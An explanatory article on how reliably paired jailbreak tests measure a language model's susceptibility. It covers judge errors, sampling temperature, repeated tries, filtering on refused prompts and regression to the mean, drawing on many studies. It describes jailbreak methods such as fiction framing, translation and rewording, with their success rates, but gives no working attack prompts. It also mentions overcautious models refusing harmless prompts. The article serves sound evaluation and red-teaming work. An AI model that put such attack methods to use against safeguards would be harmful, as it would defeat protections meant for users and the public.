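# How Reliable Are Paired-Difference Measures of Jailbreak Susceptibility in Language Models?

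## What a paired jailbreak measurement is

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for building a weapon or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model answer such a request anyway. To measure how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks, testers often send it the same harmful request twice, first in plain form (the *base prompt*) and then wrapped in an attack. A *judge*, which can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, then labels each response from the model being tested (the *target model*) as harmful or safe.

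A harmful response gets the label 1 and a safe response gets 0. The *difference score* for a request is its attacked label minus its plain label. The score is +1 if a safe response became harmful, 0 if the label did not change, and −1 if a harmful response became safe.

### From one pair to a table

Testers usually run dozens or thousands of base prompts through both conditions. The responses to the plain prompts form the *baseline arm* and the responses to the attacked versions form the *attacked arm*. Each prompt then falls into one of four cells. Here are invented results for 100 prompts:

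| | Attacked: harmful | Attacked: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: harmful** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Baseline: safe** | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A *flip* is a change of label between the arms. This table has 25 upward flips (safe to harmful) and 5 downward ones. Statisticians call flips *discordant pairs* and write *b* for the upward count and *c* for the downward count. The *jailbreak uplift* is the rise in the rate of harmful responses, here from 20% to 40%, or 20 percentage points. It equals (*b* − *c*)/*n*, so the 70 prompts whose label did not change count only toward *n*. The best-known published version is the Resilience Gap, which *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced for the industry consortium MLCommons. Goel and colleagues suggest that downward flips can happen when an attack confuses a model into a harmless response.

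Uplift differs from the more common *attack success rate*, the share of prompts for which the judge marks the attack as successful within a stated number of tries. With one try per prompt, the attack success rate in the table is 40%, and half of that was already present without the attack.

Published results often give only the totals at the edges of the table, and very different numbers of upward and downward flips can produce the same totals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 requests to three models, plain and under eight attacks, and scored the responses with three automated judges. For Vicuna-7B and an attack that sets the request inside a piece of fiction, a Qwen3 language model following a written scoring guide counted 12 harmful responses in the baseline arm and 16 in the attacked arm, an uplift of 8 percentage points. Four upward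 flips and no downward ones would produce that uplift, but so would 16 upward and 12 downward, though the two attacks would be very different.

The other two judges did not even agree on the 8 points. A keyword matcher, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, put the uplift for the same model and attack at 48 points. A fine-tuned classifier put it at minus 4. (With 50 prompts, minus 4 points is two responses, so not much should hang on the sign.)

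Some judges grade severity instead. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes instructions for a safety judge to label a response "safe" or "unsafe", and others to rate it from 1 to 5, where 1 means completely safe, 3 means that the response partly violates the policy, and 4 means clearly harmful content. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) also used a five-point scale, and found similar results with a judge that gives only two labels. On a five-point scale, the table of pairs has 25 cells, each difference score runs from −4 to +4, and uplift becomes the rise in mean severity. A cutoff turns this back into a 2×2 table but loses the size of each change. If 3 and above counts as harmful, a move from 2 to 3 is a flip, while the larger move from 3 to 5 is not.

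### Three claims from the same data

People draw at least three different conclusions from these tables:

- **This prompt flipped.** The model handled one particular request safely in its plain form and harmfully under attack. An engineer looking for failures to fix needs this claim to be true prompt by prompt.
- **The attack raises harmful responses on average.** This is a claim about (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and usually about a wider population of requests that the tested prompts are supposed to represent.
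- **Model A is more susceptible than model B.** This compares two uplifts, so it rests on four sets of labels.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a related distinction between descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. Saying that a judge changed 25 labels from safe to harmful is a description nobody can dispute. Saying that the attack would do the same to similar requests is an inference. Saying that one model is less safe than another is an evaluation, which also requires the measured rate to be a sensible proxy for safety.

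Judge errors do not affect these claims equally. Suppose an attack has no effect and the target model responds safely to all 100 prompts in both arms, but the judge wrongly flags one safe response in ten, at random. On average it will flag 10 responses in each arm, which gives about 9 upward flips and 9 downward ones, all of them false. The expected uplift is still zero, which is correct, but an engineer who reviewed the upward flips would be investigating about nine failures that never happened.

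The judge used to score a paired jailbreak result affects which of the three claims the result can support, because noise that invalidates one claim may not invalidate another.

### Why testers use the same prompts twice

Requests differ in how readily a model answers them, so if a tester sent 100 plain prompts and attacked a different 100, one batch might happen to contain easier requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap on the same exam is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better. A paired jailbreak test uses each prompt as its own control, so a request that the model would answer in any form adds one harmful response to each arm and cancels out in the subtraction.

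The gain is easy to calculate. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the attacked and baseline labels across prompts, ρ the correlation between them, and *n* the number of prompts. The variance of the difference between the two means is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_1-\bar{Y}_0)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

With two separate batches of prompts, the last term is zero. In the table above, the two variances are 0.24 and 0.16 and the correlation is about 0.36, so pairing reduces the numerator from 0.40 to 0.26 and the standard error of the 20-point uplift from 6.3 points to 5.1. An unpaired study would need about 154 prompts in each arm to reach the same standard error.

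Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two models on the same questions. In an example with a correlation of 0.5 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, pairing cuts the variance by a third. The same algebra applies to one model under two conditions.

Pairing removes only the variation that the two arms share. Miller writes each score as a mean for that question plus a random part, and only the means are correlated between arms. If the target model happens to word one answer badly, or the judge misgrades it, the other arm doesn't offset the error, and both arms add noise of this kind. Wang found that in paired comparisons, sampling different answers to a question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test of 164 questions, pairing alone lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers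 lowered it to between 2 and 4.

The correlation also has to be positive for pairing to make the estimate more precise. It could be negative if an attack works mostly on requests the model would otherwise have refused and garbles the ones it would have answered. Pairing would then make the estimate less precise.

### True scores, reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the study of mental testing, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. If a response deserves a 4 for severity and the judge gives it a 3, the error is −1. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard interpretation that a reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. The difference between two scores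 has its own reliability, which is often lower than that of either score.

Reliability depends on the responses as well as the judge. If a set is almost all refusals, there is hardly any true variance to detect, and even a good judge will have a low reliability coefficient. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a coefficient of 0.52 that an error-free scorer would also have obtained on the same responses.

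*Validity* is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure, and a judge's scores can be very consistent without being valid. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models grade 300 answers to ordinary questions three times each. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. The humans agreed closely with one another, so unreliable human ratings are probably not the reason for the low correlations.

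### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A judge that labels responses as harmful or safe can make two kinds of error, depending on the true label. It can miss a harmful response or wrongly flag a safe one, so one error rate is not enough to describe its mistakes. Suppose a judge labels 200 responses, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 16 of the harmful responses and 18 of the 180 safe ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
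|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | one minus sensitivity | 0.20 |
| Specificity | share of truly safe responses that the judge passes | 162/180 = 0.90 |
| False positive rate | one minus specificity | 0.10 |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are truly harmful | 16/34 = 0.47 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.70 |

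Precision depends on how common harmful responses are. If 100 of the 200 responses were harmful, the same judge would flag 80 of them and 10 safe ones, for a precision of 0.89. In a jailbreak test, the baseline arm usually contains fewer harmful responses than the attacked arm, so a flag there is less likely to be correct even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms. Youden's J does not depend on how common harmful responses are. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and harmful responses at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls it a standard summary of test quality.

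To estimate any of these figures, a study needs a *calibration set*, which is a set of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 such responses. A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed few successful attacks but flagged somewhat too many responses. Three general language models acting as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, at which a judge misses nearly every successful attack.

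*Differential error* means that the judge's error rates differ between the things being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both truly respond harmfully half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Youden's J is 0.6 for both, so neither accuracy nor J would show the difference. This is a practical risk, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs get worse when they grade another's.

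### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Some judge errors change or disappear when the judge grades the same response again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts changed across repeated trials. With temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to 1, the rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a benchmark of open-ended conversation gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging or voting over several runs reduces this kind of error.

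Other errors recur in every measurement, so repetition doesn't reduce them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models as essay graders and found that their severity spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated calls made each grader's score more stable but not more accurate.

A repeating error can still be harmless in a paired design. If a judge rates every response one point too severely, subtracting one arm from the other removes the extra point. But an error that depends on the attack distorts the difference. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of Vicuna's responses to an attack that translates requests into less common languages, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword matcher scored the attack as successful on all 50 requests, while the Qwen3 judge did so on 3. Rerunning the keyword matcher would not have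 exposed the mistake, because it always gives the same response the same label. A plain English request gives the model nothing to translate, so this error occurs only in the attacked arm and counts as uplift.

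## Deciding what the difference should measure

Even with a perfect judge, an uplift of 20 percentage points could mean several different things, because the figure depends on which requests the tester chose, how many responses the tester collected for each, the target model's sampling settings, and the rule for combining several responses into one result. Two testers using the same model and attack can therefore measure different things.

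A study's *estimand* is the quantity it aims to measure, and its *estimate* is the number it produces. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is pointless unless their estimands are worth comparing, a condition they call *conceptual coherence*. They draw an analogy to a drug trial that compares three-year survival in the control group with two-year survival on the new treatment, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix. They recommend specifying in advance what counts as a successful attack, which population of requests the test prompts represent, and what resources the attacker has.

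For a paired test, the definition can start from a single prompt. Let $p_{i0}$ be the probability that the target model responds harmfully to prompt $i$ in plain form, under fixed sampling settings, and let $p_{i1}$ be the same probability under attack. The jailbreak uplift is the average difference over the population of requests:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{E}_i\,[\,p_{i1}-p_{i0}\,]$$

The (*b* − *c*)/*n* from a table of pairs estimates Δ using one response per prompt in each arm.

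### Flips that happen by chance

Language models usually pick each piece of text at random from a weighted set of options, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Suppose every prompt has a 0.3 probability of a harmful response both with and without the attack. The chance of an upward flip is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of a downward flip is the same. On average, 42% of the prompts will flip even though the attack has no effect and the judge has made no mistakes.

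A different model might always answer 30 of the 100 prompts and always refuse the other 70. Its harmful rate is also 30% in both arms, but none of its prompts flip. With only one response per arm, we can't tell whether a particular prompt behaves like those of the first model or the second.

Like the random judge errors described earlier, these chance flips cancel on average, because the chance of an upward flip minus the chance of a downward one is

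$$(1-p_{i0})\,p_{i1}-p_{i0}\,(1-p_{i1})=p_{i1}-p_{i0}$$

Single responses therefore still give an unbiased estimate of Δ.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often labels change with no attack at all. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 plain harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label across the five responses, depending on the model. (These are not estimates of the flip rate in a paired test, because five responses have more chances to disagree than two, and Larsen used three labels.)

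Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of prompts that received mixed labels, but it was still between 5% and 12%. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen attributes the differences in text between runs to rounding differences in how graphics chips run the model. The judge also contributed to the mixed labels, since at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 occurred on identical responses.

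### Sampling settings are part of the definition

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that most tests of jailbreak robustness run the target model at temperature 0 or its equivalent. They object that deployed chatbots don't run this way, and that a model that looks safe at temperature 0 may still respond harmfully a significant fraction of the time in ordinary use.

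Temperature can change the rate of harmful responses to individual prompts a lot while having little effect on the average. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 plain prompts to Llama 2 13B Chat under 49 sampling configurations, with 49 responses per prompt in each. The average rate of harmful responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to produce harm, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. On the 7B version, the average rose more clearly with temperature, so a tester can't assume it will stay flat.

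Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that moving the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success rates by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. Because the ranking of attacks stayed the same, they conclude that papers need not report this temperature. That may be acceptable for a ranking, but 18 points is about the size of many uplifts that a paired study would want to detect. (Their evaluation set had only 10 prompts, so some of the movement may be noise.)

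Both arms also need to match in their other settings, or the difference will combine the effect of the attack with the effect of those settings. When Beyer and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77% to 47%.

### One try or many

A tester who collects several responses per prompt can average the labels, count the prompt as harmful if at least one response is harmful, or count it only if all of them are. If each response has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in *K* tries is

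$$1-(1-p)^K$$

This grows quickly. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

Here is an invented attack that raises the chance of a harmful response from 5% to 20% on every prompt:

| Rule for counting a prompt as harmful | Baseline | Attacked | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, harmful | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| At least one of 10 | 40% | 89% | 49 |
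| At least one of 50 | 92% | 100% | 8 |
| All of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The attack and the model are the same in every row. The uplift looks much larger with 10 tries than with one, but it nearly disappears with 50, because the plain prompt also almost always succeeds at least once.

The at-least-one rate matters when an attacker can keep asking. The average label shows how much the attack changes a typical response, and its expected value doesn't depend on how many responses the tester collects. It is therefore the natural choice for a paired difference, and Δ uses it.

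Monteuuis and colleagues use the all-harmful rule because they want to find jailbreaks that work consistently. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points, but the whole drop came from the judge's inconsistency. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, both requirements gave the same rate.

#### When the two sides get different numbers of tries

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for a rival. Huang and colleagues' attack leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the sampling settings. It had 392 tries per prompt (eight responses under each of 49 configurations), while the rival had one. With 392 tries, a prompt with only a 1% chance per try would succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which attack is more effective.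 The rival attack had also produced 500 versions of each prompt, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that giving 392 of them one try each would have been a fairer test.

The same mismatch can occur between an attack and its own baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods and counted a success if any of about 50 tries worked, but their baseline used a single response to each plain prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 0.31 and the best attack scored 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline with 50 responses per prompt at temperature 2.0, and it reached 0.83. Many of the other attacks had scored below 0.6. With the new baseline, the best attack's uplift falls from 57 percentage points to 5.

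Those 5 points are not a reliable estimate either. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study and warn against a direct comparison, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and Nguyen and colleagues saw incoherent responses even at 0.8. Beyer and colleagues point out that judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, then over 50 tries it would flag at least one response for 39% of prompts, even if every response was safe.

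Still, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful responses to 50 plain requests when they sent each one once, according to their Qwen3 judge. When they sent each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, half of the requests produced at least one harmful response. In an informal manual review, the figure was about 42%.

The comparison should therefore give both arms the same number of tries and combine the results in the same way. Otherwise, a large uplift can appear even when the attack has no effect. If every response has a 5% chance of being harmful in both arms, comparing one plain try with 50 attacked tries gives an expected uplift of 87 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the baseline to the attack's response budget and also reporting a single-try baseline, to separate the gain due to extra tries from the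 gain due to the attack.

Some attacks query the target model many times while searching for a good prompt, so it isn't always obvious what counts as a try. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 responses per request and a fiction-based attack only one. The rewriting attack did better, 64% to 32%. When both were allowed at most five responses, the fiction attack did better, 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

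Attacks that come in several versions raise the same issue. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine configurations of one attack on Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of prompts, the average success rate across configurations was 39.7%, and at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of prompts. A paired study could use any of these three rates, but a fair baseline for the 88% would also try each plain prompt several times.

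### Keeping only the prompts that the model refused

Testers often send the plain prompts first and drop any that the model answers. This makes sense because an attack can only show its effect on a request that the model would otherwise refuse. If a model always answers 40 of 100 plain prompts, even an attack that works every time can't produce an uplift above 60 percentage points. A model that answers many plain prompts could therefore look more resistant than one that answers few.

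The problem is that testers often use the same baseline response twice, first to select the prompt and then as the baseline score. Take the 100 prompts with a 0.3 probability of harm in both arms. On average, 70 of them produce a safe baseline response and stay in the test. Their baseline rate is now zero by construction, so downward flips are impossible. The useless attack still gets harmful responses on 30% of them:

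| Expected counts | Prompts | Baseline harmful | Attacked harmful | Upward flips | Downward flips | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 30 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Filtered, same baseline | 70 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 30 |
| Filtered, fresh baseline | 70 | 21 | 21 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 0 |

If a tester selects cases because one noisy measurement was extreme, the next measurement will tend to be less extreme even if nothing has changed. This is called *regression to the mean*. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after noticing that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents.

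*Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) gives an example with patients' scores. The population mean is 50, the variance between patients is 100 and the variance of the measurement error is 64, so the reliability is 100/164, or about 0.61. A patient who scores 70 at baseline has an expected second score of 50 + 0.61 × 20 = 62.2 without treatment. If a trial enrols only high scorers and has no control group, researchers could mistake that drop of almost 8 points for a treatment effect.

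In a jailbreak test, the size of the error depends on how random the responses are. If the attack does nothing and each prompt has the same probability $p_i$ in both arms, filtering and reusing the baseline creates an expected uplift of about

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{\mathrm{E}[\,1-p_i\,]}$$

If the model has a 0.3 probability of answering each prompt, the false uplift is 30 points. If the probability is 0 for half the prompts and 0.6 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but the false uplift falls to 17 points. If the model always answers 30 prompts and always refuses the rest, there is no false uplift. Filtering is therefore less risky for a model that responds consistently than for one with many borderline prompts.

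*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern in comparisons of language models on individual test questions. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where the baseline was low and mostly fell where it was high. But regression to the mean alone would not produce the opposite results found by subject. In the Llama comparison, accuracy fell in physics and rose in law, while the Qwen comparison showed the reverse.

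#### A study that filtered on refusals

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) kept only the prompts that each model had refused (66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o), tested 25 rewordings of each, and labelled the responses by hand. Only 5.3% of GPT-4.1's responses and 4.4% of GPT-4o's complied fully or partly, but 32% of the prompts for GPT-4.1 and 28% of those for GPT-4o got at least one such response.

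Heverin concludes that single-prompt tests overestimate safety. That may well be true, but the results don't show how much the rewording contributed, because the study has no control in which the model received the original prompt 25 times unchanged. Some prompts would probably have succeeded through repetition alone.

The failures were also concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 5.3% chance of failing per try, about 74% of GPT-4.1's prompts would have failed at least once, but only 32% did. Requests for the text of ransomware notes succeeded in 24% of GPT-4.1's runs, while requests for malware code never did. Most prompts were probably refused consistently, and a minority were close to the borderline, where a single screening response is weak evidence of how often the model would comply.

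Filtering can also leave no cases to test. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured whether added text could get language models to approve hazardous genetic designs, using only cases that the model had refused without it. One model refused none of its six cases. The analysis code still returned a flip rate of 0.0, which looks like perfect resistance, but *BioFirewall* correctly treats the result as missing.

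#### Selecting on one run and measuring on another

The remedy is to use one baseline run to select the prompts and a fresh one to measure the difference. The fresh baseline serves as a control group. It contains about as many harmful responses as the attacked arm, so the false uplift disappears, as the last row of the table shows. The fresh run needs new responses and new verdicts from the judge, and the selection run must not be used in the subtraction.

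Stricter screening can't replace a fresh baseline, because a prompt with a 5% chance of a harmful response will still produce ten refusals in a row 60% of the time. At temperature 0, a fresh baseline changes little because a second run will mostly repeat the first, but there is also less random variation to correct.

Filtering changes what the difference measures, even with a fresh baseline. It now measures uplift on the prompts that this model refused during screening, and the filter would keep a different set for another model. To compare two models, a tester could use all the prompts or only those that both models refused during screening. Either way, readers need to know how many prompts the filter removed.

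### Prompts that are not really harmful

A high baseline rate may reflect the prompts rather than the model. Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts covering 16 categories of content that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Baseline rates ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

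They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One prompt clearly called for a violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, without asking it to produce any. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on such uses, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

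Subtraction only partly corrects for harmless prompts. If the model answers one both with and without the attack, the prompt adds nothing to the uplift but still counts toward *n*. With 30 such prompts out of 100, an attack that raises the harmful rate from 0 to 50% on the other 70 has a measured uplift of 35 points. Harmless prompts can also inflate the uplift. If an overcautious model refuses one in plain form but answers it under attack, a judge that treats every answer as harmful will record an upward flip. Limiting the set to prompts the model refuses in plain form removes the first kind of prompt but not the second.

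Ambiguous prompts can also add chance flips. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses shared the same label. Beyer and colleagues recommend including only requests that most developers would consider harmful. They note that even AdvBench contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. AdvBench supplied all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests and more than half of Larsen's.

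Harmful prompts can still be a poor basis for comparing categories. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a test set might contain the equivalent of a beginner's exam on adult content and a graduate exam on hate speech. A difference in success rates could then come entirely from prompt difficulty. If the prompts in each category were a representative sample of what users send, the difference would show which kind of harmful request the model complies with more often in real use.

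## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Testers want to know the uplift in truly harmful responses, but they see only the judge's labels. How far the measured uplift strays from the true one depends on where the judge makes mistakes as well as how often. Three kinds of mistake call for different checks:

- *Rerun error* (verdicts that change on a second grading): regrade the same responses, which requires no human labels.
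- *Shared error* (mistakes that repeat, at the same rates in both arms): compare the judge's labels with human ones.
- *Differential error*: compare the judge's labels with human ones separately in each arm, because one accuracy figure for both arms together can hide the difference.

The table below gives the expected uplift, in percentage points, for two invented attacks. One leaves the true harmful rate at 20%, and the other doubles it to 40%.

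| Judge | Attack does nothing | Attack works |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 20 |
| Sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9 in both arms | 0 | 14 |
| Same, but specificity falls to 0.7 under attack | 16 | 26 |
| Same, but sensitivity falls to 0.5 under attack | −6 | 2 |

If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack, they shrink a real average uplift but don't create one where none exists. This is true whether the judge's mistakes repeat or vary from run to run. If the rates differ, they can produce a large measured uplift for an attack that doesn't work, or hide most of the effect of one that does.

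### Verdicts that change on a second grading

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more consistent but not fully repeatable, as many testers assume it does. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature for its judge, so the model provider applied its default of 1.0. For some items near the line between pass and fail, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 identical runs, which is about as unstable as a two-way verdict can be. With the temperature set to 0, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed verdict, even under greedy decoding, which makes the model always choose the most likely next piece of text. Some newer models don't offer the setting, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for which Anthropic has deprecated it.

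Tamba's seven items were all borderline, so they don't show how often a judge changes its verdict on a typical response. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), 11 language models judged which of two responses to a safety-related prompt was safer, with the temperature at 0. Most of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts on a second run, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of theirs. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three newer models each graded 15 bar-exam answers three times at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were not.

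If a judge gives different verdicts on the same response 5% of the time, a 1,000-prompt test would show about 50 false flips even if the attack changed none of the responses. A tester can measure this noise by grading the baseline arm twice and tabulating the paired verdicts, since every flip between the two gradings comes from the judge.

The flips usually come from a minority of responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0 changed its verdict on only 7 of 29 questions, but on one of those it did so half the time. Averages are steadier than individual scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average score and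 the true level stayed at about 0.88.

Testers who run a judge on their own hardware may be able to remove rerun error entirely. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that restarting a model's server changed the text of about a quarter of its answers and 1.38% of the grades, even though the grading was deterministic. Nothing changed in a *batch-invariant* mode, which stops the calculation for one request from depending on the other requests in the queue. The experiment covered models answering questions and writing code, but the mode should also work for a language model acting as a judge.

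Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, as Tiwari's two judges showed. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 14 judges. But on one benchmark, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 37% of comparisons.

### Errors that both arms share

To find repeatable errors, a tester needs labels from people. The precision and recall that Gao measured against the majority verdict of three annotators imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful. They also show how often each judge would flag the same set:

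| Judge | Responses flagged | Youden's J | Measured uplift if the true uplift is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% | 1 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 0.81 | 16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 0.52 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 0.17 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 0.05 | 1 |

The last column assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both arms. When an attack turns a safe response into a harmful one, the chance of a flag rises from the false positive rate to the sensitivity. Youden's J is the gap between those two rates, so the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by J. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, even a very effective attack would seem to do almost nothing.

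These are small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might raise their recall. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned model that comes with the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, had an advantage because its developers assembled these 596 responses to validate it.

A judge can agree with a reference judge on most responses and still be useless for measuring uplift in compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same 900 responses and the same four categories, one of which was compliance with the harmful request. One model never used the compliance category, yet it matched the reference judge on 78.0% of responses. Any uplift measured with this model would be zero, whatever the attack did. Three of the eight models had some version of this problem, and with them included, the reported amount of compliance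 varied by a factor of 22 to 25 on the main sets of responses. A simple count of how often a judge uses each label would reveal the problem before anyone labels a response by hand.

Other judges tend to overcount compliance. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals.

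Human labels contain errors too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 responses on which the automated judge had disagreed with the first human label, without seeing that label or the judge's verdict. They overturned 18 of the 84 human labels, which lowered the judge's measured error rate. But they didn't recheck responses on which the judge and the first labeller agreed, so they couldn't catch mistakes that both had made. The procedure could therefore lower the judge's measured error rate but not raise it. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements as well would remove that bias.

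### Errors that differ between the arms

An attack can change the form of a response as well as its content, and judges classify some forms more accurately than others. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) measured error rates on several types of response that are easy to misclassify. Three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each giving a simple yes-or-no verdict, were wrong on average on 8% to 14% of refusals, 62% of substantive answers and no incoherent responses. A matcher that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a response did well on refusals but counted every incoherent response as a successful jailbreak.

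Differential error can therefore arise even if the judge treats each type of response the same way in both arms. Nguyen and colleagues' keyword matcher is an example, because only the attacked arm contained the translations it misclassified as jailbreaks.

Davis and colleagues also report that changing only the judge moved one attack's success rate from 6% to 88%. Each judge had its own run and guided the attack during it, so the 82-point gap isn't purely a difference in grading.

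Writing style has a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe responses in other styles. New human labels matched the original labels on at least 99% of the rewritten responses, so the harmfulness had hardly changed. On the storytelling versions, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, while its false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.14. The error rates of Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, changed much less, with false negatives falling from 0.04 to 0.02 and false positives rising from 0.12 to 0.18.

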